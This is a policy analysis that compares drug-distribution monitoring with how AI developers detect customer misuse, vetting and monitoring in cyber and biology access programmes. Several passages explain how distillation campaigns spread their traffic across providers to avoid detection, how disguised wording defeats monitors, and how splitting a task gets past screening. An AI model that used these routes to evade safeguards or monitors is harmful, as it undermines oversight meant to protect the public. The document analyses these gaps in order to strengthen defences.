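Distributors had asked the DEA for ARCOS totals that did not identify their competitors. The DEA released a basic lookup tool in February 2018, and the SUPPORT Act, passed that October, required the agency to provide more data. The tool's supplier counts and six-month totals would show each of the three distributors in the example that the pharmacy had bought 108,000 doses in all, not just the 36,000 that distributor had sold it.

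The distributors that GAO interviewed called the 2019 version of the tool a step in the right direction but found it awkward to use. They had to search for one pharmacy at a time, and each company had only one login. If a distributor had 5,000 customers and a search took two minutes, checking them all once would take about 167 hours. The tool also combined all strengths of a drug, so distributors could not use it to see whether a pharmacy had switched to the tablets most in demand on the street.

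The tool's count of suppliers could also mislead, because it counted each of a distributor's warehouses separately. The DEA replied that each warehouse has its own registration and that the total quantity matters more than the number of suppliers. It was reluctant to add detail, because distributors might use the tool for market research and learn about competitors' contracts. In September 2019, officials said they had put improvements aside for more urgent work. The DEA agreed with GAO's recommendation to work with the industry on solutions. There is no public count of diverting pharmacies that the tool has exposed.

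### The distributors' clearinghouse

AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal and McKesson promised a more ambitious system in their national opioid settlement with 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. The Clearinghouse Advisory Panel's *Controlled Substance Data Clearinghouse Request for Proposal* (2022) sets out the plan. The three companies would report their sales daily, by customer, product and quantity, and name the pharmacies they had refused or dropped because of concerns about controlled drugs. The data would include ordinary medicines, so that users could see what share of a pharmacy's business came from controlled drugs. The panel also wanted dispensing records from pharmacies and, later, sales data from other distributors.

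The design deals with the DEA's worry about market research. A distributor would see a pharmacy's total orders but no data specific to any other distributor. State regulators would have their own access, and nobody could sell the data.

In its final phase, the clearinghouse might take over the thresholds. It would compare each order with a common limit before shipment and tell the distributor whether to hold the order. It would also need rules for dividing a customer's allowance among that customer's distributors. In the example, a common limit of 15,000 would leave the pharmacy 3,000 doses short, and somebody would have to decide which distributor should refuse to ship them.

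The panel planned to start the first phase in November 2023 and provisionally scheduled the last for November 2025. About a year after the planned start, in its 2025 fiscal year, Cencora (formerly AmerisourceBergen) was still working with a vendor to implement the clearinghouse, according to its *Helping combat the opioid epidemic*. McKesson's website still described the clearinghouse in the future tense in August 2026, but this is weak evidence of a delay because companies often leave such pages unchanged for years. Neither company reports any results, so the clearinghouse gives AI companies a design to study but no evidence that it works.

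The settlement has more visibly changed how each distributor runs its own system. Sales departments may no longer take part in decisions about thresholds, and Cardinal may not tell customers their limits or warn them that they are getting close. The distributors agreed to keep such measures for ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). These rules address the practices that weakened thresholds in West Virginia, but they don't let a distributor see its competitors' sales.

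### Several model makers, several routes

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI on Chinese distillation suggests that such campaigns normally use several suppliers. All six companies the agencies accuse used models from at least two US developers. DeepSeek and Moonshot used models from all four that the agencies name: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. According to the agencies, the companies spread their work over several providers and platforms so that no single one could detect it, and their software switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one.

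The same customer can use Claude directly, through a cloud platform and through an aggregator (a service like OpenRouter that offers many companies' models). The agencies report that aggregators automatically obscure information about their users. Anthropic may therefore see one customer as two or three unrelated ones, or see only the aggregator.

In this respect an AI developer is in a similar position to Mallinckrodt, with cloud platforms and aggregators as its distributors. It could ask them for the equivalent of chargeback data, a regular report of how much each end customer used. It has some bargaining power because they need its permission to sell the model. But an aggregator might reasonably fear that the developer would use the reports to win over the aggregator's customers.

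Adding up a customer's usage across AI developers would be less informative than adding up a pharmacy's pills across distributors. If a pharmacy buys 6,000 oxycodone tablets from each of three distributors, the tablets are interchangeable, so the total of 18,000 is the figure that matters. A million tokens from Claude and a million from GPT may serve different purposes, and honest companies often use both. Someone who distills coding skills from one model and writing style from another is diverting from each developer separately. Totals would be more useful against resellers, who can switch their users from one model to another.

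Developers would probably gain more from telling each other who they have caught and how. A payment card, a network address or a distinctive prompt can link accounts at different companies even if each account's usage looks normal.

Sometimes the distiller isn't a customer of any developer. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers direct distillation campaigns easier to stop than the purchase of other people's conversations with a model. The original conversations may be entirely honest, and the sale takes place outside any developer's systems, so pooling customer records would not reveal it.

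### Checking who the customer is

Identity checks make it harder to use many accounts. OpenAI introduced organisation verification for some of its advanced models in April 2025. Somebody at the organisation had to present a government identity document from a country OpenAI serves, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Verifying 5,000 organisations at once would therefore have required documents from 5,000 people.

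An identity document shows that a person exists and has agreed to vouch for an account, but not who will use the account, much as a DEA registration doesn't show where a pharmacy's tablets go. A reseller can pay strangers to verify accounts, as criminals recruit money mules. Enforcing Anthropic's ban on companies with majority owners in China requires a separate check of who owns the customer, and an owner can hide behind a chain of companies in other countries.

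If each supplier checks identities separately, a customer one supplier turns away can apply to another. A common rule would at least hold them all to the same minimum standard. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for cloud companies. It would have required them to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained certain powerful AI models on the companies' computers. The proposal followed an executive order of January 2021 and was still not a final rule in 2025.

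The Commerce Department's rule would fit API access imperfectly, because the department wrote it for services that rent out computing power on which customers can run software of their choice. Someone who only sends questions to Claude is not doing that, so a distiller could probably collect millions of answers without coming under the rule. The rule would apply more naturally if the distiller then rented American computers to train a model on those answers.

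### What companies and the government now share

AI companies had started to exchange warnings before the distillation cases became public. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. When Anthropic published its February accusations, it called for rapid, coordinated action by the industry and governments, and said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI laboratories and cloud providers. Anthropic also receives information from what it calls "intelligence partners", which *Threat Intelligence* lists among its sources.

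Public reports are a slower way to share information. Anthropic hopes the findings in its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) will help other developers recognise similar patterns on their own platforms. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt that began in early July to manipulate OpenAI's models into reproducing the hidden reasoning behind their answers. Almost three months passed between the first known activity and publication, so a distiller could have used the same method on another company's models before the report appeared. A private warning could have reached that company sooner.

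Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers an April memo by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. According to ASIS International, Kratsios planned to share information with US AI companies about foreign distillation attempts, help them coordinate, and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. The September advisory urges model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare their records, but does not require it.

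An indicator from another company could make a supplier's flags much more accurate. In the earlier example of a million accounts, a first check flagged 90 diverting accounts and 9,999 honest ones. Suppose that a shared list of cards and network addresses matches 30% of diverting accounts and 0.1% of honest ones (both percentages are invented). It would match 27 of the 90 and about 10 of the 9,999, so 73% of the accounts flagged by both would be diverting, compared with 0.9% of those flagged by the first check alone. The list would miss the other 63 diverting accounts, and it can expose only people whom some supplier has already noticed.

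### Whom must a supplier tell?

AI companies have narrower reporting duties than drug distributors. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include catastrophes that a model contributed to, but not ordinary resale or distillation. US online services must also report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national centre. Neither duty would require a company to report a customer for secretly passing Claude to barred users.

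A company that still wants to report voluntarily has to consider what happens if it is wrong. Federal law clearly protects banks from customers' lawsuits over suspicious activity reports. Another provision lets banks share information with one another about suspected money laundering, with similar protection if they follow the rules.

The closest equivalent for AI companies is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share signs of cyberattacks and exempts that sharing from antitrust law. Congress let the Act lapse in September 2025 and then revived it temporarily, so it is an uncertain basis for a permanent system. Its definition of a threat also excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. An AI company could probably share details of a stolen API key under the Act, but it would have a weaker case for sharing details of a customer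 who used a real name, paid the bill and resold the model's answers. Its case for sharing details of distillation through false identities would fall somewhere between those two.

Where the US Stored Communications Act applies, it protects the contents of a customer's conversations more strongly than the customer's account details, whether the recipient is a private company or the government. A company may generally share account details with another private company, but it needs a specific legal ground to give them to the government. It isn't settled whether the Act covers every AI model's API, and customer contracts or European data protection law may impose further limits. A company that shares scrambled card numbers but not prompts will have fewer legal difficulties than one that sends whole conversations to a competitor.

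Competition law restricts joint decisions more than shared warnings. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement among the leading suppliers to refuse the same customers is riskier because it could be an illegal boycott, especially if the customer competes with them, as a distiller is by definition trying to do. The suppliers would be safer if each decided for itself after seeing the evidence.

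### The case for a common register

A shared register would list customers that suppliers had banned or refused, and perhaps all verified customers. It would stop a reseller from moving from one supplier to another, and an honest customer might have to prove its identity only once. Small suppliers would benefit most, because they lack the investigators and the broad view of the market that Anthropic and OpenAI have.

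The strongest reason to hesitate over a shared register of bans is that it would also spread mistakes. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. If every ban had gone straight onto a register that other suppliers obeyed, those customers could have lost access to all the leading models until somebody corrected the entry. Being able to switch suppliers helps diverters, but it also protects honest customers from one company's errors. A pharmacy that one distributor cuts off can now look for another, and that second supplier may be essential for patients who need buprenorphine.

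Suppliers could limit a shared list to cases that an investigator had confirmed, with a reason and an expiry date for each entry. Customers could have a right to see and challenge entries about them. Distributors told GAO that seeing another distributor's suspicious orders would not help them, because each company judges orders by its own method and they would not know how the other had reached its decision. AI companies would have the same difficulty with a list of banned accounts that gave no reasons.

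A duty to report to the government would not depend on the companies' goodwill. It would also let an agency combine records that competitors should not see. But the DEA's experience shows how quickly reports can outgrow an agency's capacity to use them. The DEA recorded the following outcomes for suspicious-order reports, as of early 2024:

| Status | Reports from 2020 | Reports from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
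| Led to an investigation | 7,886 | 4,564 |
| Related to an existing investigation | 7,020 | 10,867 |
| No further action | 338,959 | 708,263 |
| Pending | 34,620 | 337,009 |
| Total | 388,485 | 1,060,703 |

The number of reports nearly tripled, but the number that led to an investigation fell by 42%. Only about 1.5% of the 2023 reports were linked to any investigation, new or existing. That share may rise as the DEA works through the pending reports, and the agency can learn from a report without opening a case.

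Cardinal's practice helps to explain this. It automatically cancels and reports every order above a threshold, and Lindahl and Watson state that a report does not mean Cardinal suspects diversion. If it does suspect a customer of diversion, it stops supplying that customer with all controlled drugs. The DEA therefore receives reports of both routine threshold crossings and serious suspicions. Cardinal also tells California regulators which customers it has refused or dropped, and these much rarer reports are probably more useful.

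An AI company with a similar duty could produce far more reports. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in six months, more than ten times the number of suspicious-order reports the DEA received in all of 2023. Most of those bans were probably not worth an official's time. A duty limited to confirmed campaigns, linked groups of accounts or attempts at serious harm would produce fewer reports, each with some explanation. Companies would then have to decide which cases qualified, and the distributors' record shows that companies may decide in their own favour when a customer is valuable.

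### Models without a supplier

No register or reporting duty can cover models that people run themselves. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, anyone with a suitable computer can download the model and use it without an account. The developer doesn't see these users' requests and cannot withdraw their copies. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot used for distillation includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published. If Moonshot ran it on its own computers, OpenAI would have had no requests to examine.

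ARCOS has a similar gap, since it records lawful sales but not heroin or illicitly made fentanyl. Unlike a copied model, though, those drugs need a continuing supply, which police can intercept.

Distillation can also copy some of a monitored model's abilities into a model that nobody monitors. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If a laboratory publishes the weights of a model distilled from Claude, people whom Anthropic would refuse can use some of Claude's abilities without buying access from anyone. Anthropic expects such models to lack many of Claude's safeguards.

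Tighter checks on API customers therefore matter most for abilities that open-weight models do not yet have. A free, downloadable model can help with a simple program, but someone who wants the most capable model for a difficult cyberattack may still need an account, at least until a comparable open model appears. If the best open models are only months behind, a supplier has to detect diversion of its newest abilities within those months for that to make much difference.

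## Would a customer's declared purpose make a better baseline?

A supplier can also compare what a customer does with what the customer said it would do. This comparison is most promising in narrow services, such as a tool for designing proteins, where the supplier can ask each customer to state a specific purpose and honest customers do fairly similar work. AI companies already collect such declarations in restricted programmes for cyber and biology work. Nobody has published a test of how much misuse it would detect.

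### What a declaration adds

A declared purpose exists before the first request and stays the same until the customer amends it, unlike a baseline built from the customer's own past. It also works for a customer with no close peers. Cardinal used similar logic when it set limits based on product mix, comparing a pharmacy's opioid orders with the rest of its business.

On a general API, most declared purposes would be too broad to serve as a useful baseline. For example, "We build software for businesses" covers almost any request. A supplier could use declared purposes only for services where misuse is especially dangerous and there are few legitimate users.

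Volume thresholds might also work better in such services. In the log-normal calculation, a limit of three times the average worked well only when customers' usage was similar. Laboratories with similar staff and equipment may resemble one another as much as pharmacies do, though there are no public figures on this. But a group that works entirely by computer might generate a million designs, while a group that tests each one at the bench needs fifty.

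False flags are also easier to review in a small service. Suppose 2,000 approved laboratories use a protein-design tool and one misuses it. A rule that catches that laboratory and wrongly flags 1% of the others produces about 21 flags, so its precision is under 5%. But one analyst with a known contact at each laboratory could review all 21 in a few days. Among a million accounts, the same false-positive rate produced 9,999 false flags.

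### Institutions that vouch for their researchers

The most detailed proposal of this kind concerns biological AI tools, which design proteins or predict their structure. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that a supplier cannot reliably judge these tools' outputs. A search for similarity to known pathogens misses new designs that don't resemble them, and no current software can reliably tell from a protein's sequence whether it is harmful. The paper therefore proposes that suppliers check who the user is and whether the work fits the stated research, much as banks check customers and then monitor their payments.

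Under their plan, a researcher applies for access through a university, company or other research institution, which confirms the researcher's identity and role and vouches for the proposed use. The supplier keeps a list of institutions it trusts. To decide which to include, the supplier might look for a biosafety committee, federally funded research subject to oversight, or a good compliance record. It would ask for more if the tool were more dangerous, so a model that can design whole genomes would require a higher standard of trust than a small protein model. Suppliers would also refuse anyone on government sanctions lists or with a conviction under biological weapons laws.

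Once a researcher has access, software compares each generated sequence with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If it finds a resemblance that the declared work does not explain, the supplier can freeze the output while a person reviews it. Feldman and colleagues give the example of an influenza vaccine researcher, who will naturally generate sequences that resemble viral proteins. A reviewer would check the declaration and let the work continue. The reviewer would investigate further if the same sequences came from a user who had declared an analysis of mitochondrial genomes.

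The supplier also monitors each user over a longer period for repeated flagged outputs, unexpected patterns of access and other departures from the declared research. If these signals together cross a threshold, they prompt a review. Software never suspends a user on its own. A user who breaks the rules loses access, and an institution that repeatedly vouches for such users can lose access for all its staff.

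The plan gives no threshold values or method for weighing the signals. Feldman and colleagues leave review times, appeals and the exact criteria for trusting an institution to each supplier. They did not test the plan on real or simulated users, so its false-positive rate and the share of misuse it would catch are unknown. They call the banks' system a proven model, but most bank alerts are false, and banks at least have records of past laundering cases to learn from.

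The order of the checks also leaves a gap. In the influenza example, the reviewer looks at the declaration only after the software has found a resemblance to a known pathogen. A truly novel design would not trigger that review, and this is the same failing that led Feldman and colleagues to propose the plan. Only the long-term monitoring could detect a harmless-looking sequence unrelated to the declared research, and they specify that part least.

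The general idea appeared earlier in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023), which listed KYC checks among its particularly promising measures and noted that hosting a tool, instead of releasing it, lets the supplier monitor misuse and revoke access. The paper did not explain how a supplier would compare a customer's use with their declared purpose.

### A separate service for biology questions

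Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were current, proposes a different arrangement for general chat models. The developer removes sensitive biology from the main model's training data, then trains a second model with it included and offers that model through a separate API. Users must show a passport or similar document and pay perhaps five times the normal price, which pays for monitoring and discourages them from using the service for anything else.

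Several AI systems then check each question and answer for signs of bioterrorism, and experts read the most suspicious ones. The monitors might be given the user's background and stated reason for access. The service could also reject any question that is not about biology, partly because someone might disguise a dangerous question so well that the monitors fail to recognise its subject. This rule would compare questions with the service's declared purpose, which is the same for every user.

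Redwood Research calculates that the monitors can be quite poor. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers, and each question has only a 5% chance of reaching an expert who recognises it. The chance of catching the attacker before the last answer is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per question, an honest user who asks 100 questions has a 9.5% chance of having an expert read at least one of them. This is tolerable if the expert simply clears it.

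The result assumes that the monitors have an independent chance of catching each question. If an attacker finds a wording that the monitors never recognise, all 100 questions will pass. In the extreme case, the monitors always catch 5% of attackers and never catch the rest, so the overall chance of catching an attacker is 5%. The result also depends on the number of questions. If an attacker needed only ten good answers, the chance of catching them would be 40% even with independent checks. Redwood Research assumes that serious help with a biological weapon takes hundreds of questions, but acknowledges that its conclusion could depend on this. It suggests testing the service by having experts try about 50 varied dangerous questions, with the aim that the monitors would almost certainly catch them.

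### The programmes AI companies run

Anthropic blocks most cyber work on its generally available models, because finding a weakness in order to repair it takes the same skills as finding one to exploit. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the exception for vetted security professionals. In October 2026 the company replaced a single level of access with three:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target review time |
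|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming weaknesses | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, every applicant verifies their identity or business and describes their security work. A company's own red team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, must also confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for the highest level.

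Several of the conditions would also make resale harder. Approval covers independent bug hunting and security work on the customer's own systems. Work for clients needs a separate approval, and Anthropic does not yet approve any product that lets a customer's own customers prompt the model. On the ordinary API, requests from hundreds of unrelated people may come from a popular app or from a reseller. This programme allows neither, so the supplier does not have to tell them apart. The two higher levels also limit the number of users and ban long-lived API keys, which are easy to pass on.

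Anthropic requires data retention for participants in its Cyber Verification Program, though some organisations are exempt, and people review the automated flags by default. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes this as closer surveillance in exchange for access without the filters. That slightly overstates the access, because Anthropic still prohibits some activities at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

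OpenAI launched its equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added access levels for people who provide further proof that they defend computer systems, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports. OpenAI also gave the US and British government AI institutes access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate its abilities and safeguards. Those evaluations can show what an approved user could do with the model, but not how well OpenAI chooses those users.

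OpenAI offers a specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to selected institutions. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) lists the conditions for access, including strong security controls and legitimate research aimed at better health. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives certain institutions more detailed answers on subjects that could be used for good or harm, while still blocking help with weapons. OpenAI admits there that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers.

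The contract in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which covers the company's mainline models, is the closest thing to a declared-purpose baseline in use today. An applicant's research purpose must fit its institution's mission. An approved customer may use the programme only for the activities described in its application, and must tell OpenAI about any material change. A false statement or a failure to report a change is a material breach. The customer must also report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

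These terms let OpenAI act on a mismatch, but they do not mention checking for one. Neither company describes a system that routinely compares a customer's requests with its application. Their programme descriptions also omit how many applicants they have refused, how many approved customers they have removed, and how many flags proved false. Anthropic says Red Team reviews are taking longer than planned because of high demand.

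Published misuse cases are poor evidence of how vetted customers behave. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* reported that Anthropic had banned scientists whose work might contribute to weapons, but some of them had reached Claude through a reseller or a covert platform.

### A laboratory that changes subject

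Suppose a university laboratory tells a supplier that it will use a protein-design tool to make industrial enzymes more stable in hot washing water. In the first six months it generates 9,600, 10,100, 9,900, 10,300, 9,800 and 10,000 designs. In the seventh month it again generates 10,000, but 4,000 of them are for viral surface proteins. Similar laboratories average 8,000 designs a month.

The supplier uses software to sort designs by subject and reviews any customer with more than 10% of its designs outside the declared purpose.

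| Rule | Limit | Seventh month | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of the last six months | 10,300 designs | 10,000 | No |
| Own four-month average, times 3 | 30,000 designs | 10,000 | No |
| Peer average, times 3 | 24,000 designs | 10,000 | No |
| Share outside declared purpose | 10% | 40% | Yes |

No sensible volume limit can catch the change, because the laboratory's volume has stayed the same. Tighter limits would only flag more laboratories with busy months.

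The supplier could also notice the change without a declaration, by comparing the laboratory's current subjects with its past ones. But as with any baseline drawn from a customer's own history, a lasting change would soon become part of the baseline, and the supplier would miss a laboratory that had worked on viruses from the first day. A comparison with its declared purpose would flag that laboratory every month until it explained the mismatch.

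There may be a good explanation. Vaccine developers often need a viral protein to hold a particular shape so that the immune system learns to recognise the right target. A developer might have asked this laboratory for help because it is good at making proteins stable. The researchers might not think their purpose had changed, since they are still doing protein-stability work. For the rule to flag a change like this, the declaration has to name the proteins or organisms as well as the technique.

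An investigator could ask for the agreement with the vaccine developer and the biosafety committee's approval, and check that both predate the first viral design. A researcher with a private project, or a thief using the laboratory's account, would find these documents hard to produce. They are better evidence than Masters usually had when a pharmacy explained a large order.

A single 10% limit is too crude, though, because the laboratory could make 900 viral designs a month without crossing it. The supplier would do better with a generous limit for harmless subjects, such as other enzymes, and a strict one for viruses. If the software mistook 0.1% of enzyme designs for viral ones, an honest laboratory would appear to make about ten viral designs a month. With a limit of 20, random errors would push only about one such laboratory in 600 over it each month, or three of the 2,000. In practice,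 errors would be less evenly spread, and a laboratory whose enzyme resembled a viral protein might cross the limit every month.

### Vague, false and outdated declarations

Customers have a reason to describe their work broadly, because a broad description is hard to violate. OpenAI's list of acceptable activities includes biomedical research, genomics and computational biology, which together cover most of the subject. A supplier can require more detail, but then more of a customer's ordinary work will fall outside the declaration.

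A dishonest customer would do better to declare a purpose that covers the forbidden work than to declare a vague one. Anyone who wanted to generate sequences resembling influenza could declare vaccine research, and a reviewer who relied only on the declaration would clear every flag. The institution is supposed to prevent this, since it should know whether the applicant has a vaccine project. A declaration of virus research could also lead the supplier to ask for more evidence at the start. If the declaration proves false, the supplier can close the account without having to prove that anyone meant to build a weapon.

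Honest declarations go out of date, because research often leads somewhere unexpected. If each of the 2,000 laboratories took up a new subject every two years, there would be about 83 changes a month. OpenAI's terms require customers to report such changes beforehand. If four in five laboratories did so, the supplier would have to ask about the other 17 or so. That is a modest workload, provided that reporting a change is quick and doesn't interrupt the research. But if the supplier accepts every change without checking it, the declaration becomes as weak as a drug threshold that McKesson raised on request.

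### Agents and security testers

An AI agent makes it harder to say what a customer's purpose is. An agent asked to make an enzyme more stable might read papers, write software, order supplies and compare the enzyme with related enzymes from dangerous organisms. If the supplier judged these steps one by one, most would look unrelated to enzyme stability.

The purpose rule works better when sensitive work is kept separate. On its API platform, Anthropic makes approved customers assign their cyber access to a specific workspace, so their other traffic goes elsewhere. A biology supplier could do the same and apply the purpose rule only to finished designs in that workspace, not to every step.

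The opposite problem is an agent that splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that customers of DNA-synthesis companies can already evade screening by splitting up an order or having AI redesign the sequence, and recommends that the companies check orders together. *BioFirewall* (2026) presents working software for AI agents that design genomes. It similarly tracks related requests across a session, and it sets users' permissions according to the risk and their verified legitimacy. However, somebody else has to supply the legitimacy check, because the software only provides a place to plug one in. Its session monitor can also miss new ways of disguising a task.

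For cyber work, a declared subject such as "penetration testing" is often not enough, because an authorised tester and a criminal may ask for the same attack on the same kind of server. The difference is whether the server's owner agreed. A better baseline would be a list of the systems a customer may test, such as its own, so that a request aimed at any other system would fall outside the declared purpose. This would not work for people who look for bugs in many companies' products for rewards, because they have no fixed list of targets.

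### Researchers without a well-known institution

A scheme that relies on trusted institutions favours researchers who belong to one. A US supplier will probably recognise a large American university more readily than a small college, a new company or a public-health laboratory in a poorer country. Feldman and colleagues suggest federally funded research as one sign of trust, but many good foreign institutions don't have any.

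They reply that an institution could sponsor an outsider, and that people with no affiliation rarely need tools capable of designing a pandemic agent. The second point is reasonable for the most dangerous tools but weaker for the rest. Sponsorship is also a lot to ask, because the sponsor gains little and may lose its own access if the outsider misbehaves. Feldman and colleagues would treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk. That would be a poor sign, since a cautious institution might refuse every stranger, much as distributors afraid of the DEA turned away honest pharmacies.

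Anthropic accepts other kinds of proof in its cyber programme. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify for the Red Team level if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers and can show recent work for a client. Individuals can get the lowest level with an identity document and a description of their work. Even a highly skilled self-taught researcher cannot get the higher levels alone.

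Suppliers can also reduce the burden by restricting less. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because too many were false positives. Most biologists therefore need special access less. But the model still refuses virology and toxicology work that could also help an attacker, so a small laboratory studying a local outbreak would still need special access.

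Strict rules may also push researchers towards tools with no rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and more than 61% of those were fully open source. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their plan cannot cover such tools, and suggest using export controls or conditions on federal funding to keep the most capable new ones on suppliers' own computers.

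### Insiders

Someone with a real post at an approved institution can pass every entry check. If their declared work is already close to the forbidden subject, a few dangerous requests will not look like a change of purpose. Feldman and colleagues concede that such slow, careful misuse is hard to detect, and that a government could set up a front institution to vouch for its own people.

Suppliers partly address this by making the institution watch its own staff. OpenAI asks biology customers about measures such as background checks, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for handling insider threats. Colleagues may notice things that a supplier cannot, such as an experiment that nobody approved or a researcher who works on a project only at night.

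The threat of punishing the whole institution could undermine this. A university that reports one researcher's misuse might lose a tool that hundreds of others depend on, so its managers have a reason to handle it internally. The drug distributors had a similar conflict when they were supposed to report a valuable customer. A supplier could reduce the temptation by removing only the researcher when an institution reports promptly, and punishing the whole institution only when it hides misuse it knows about.
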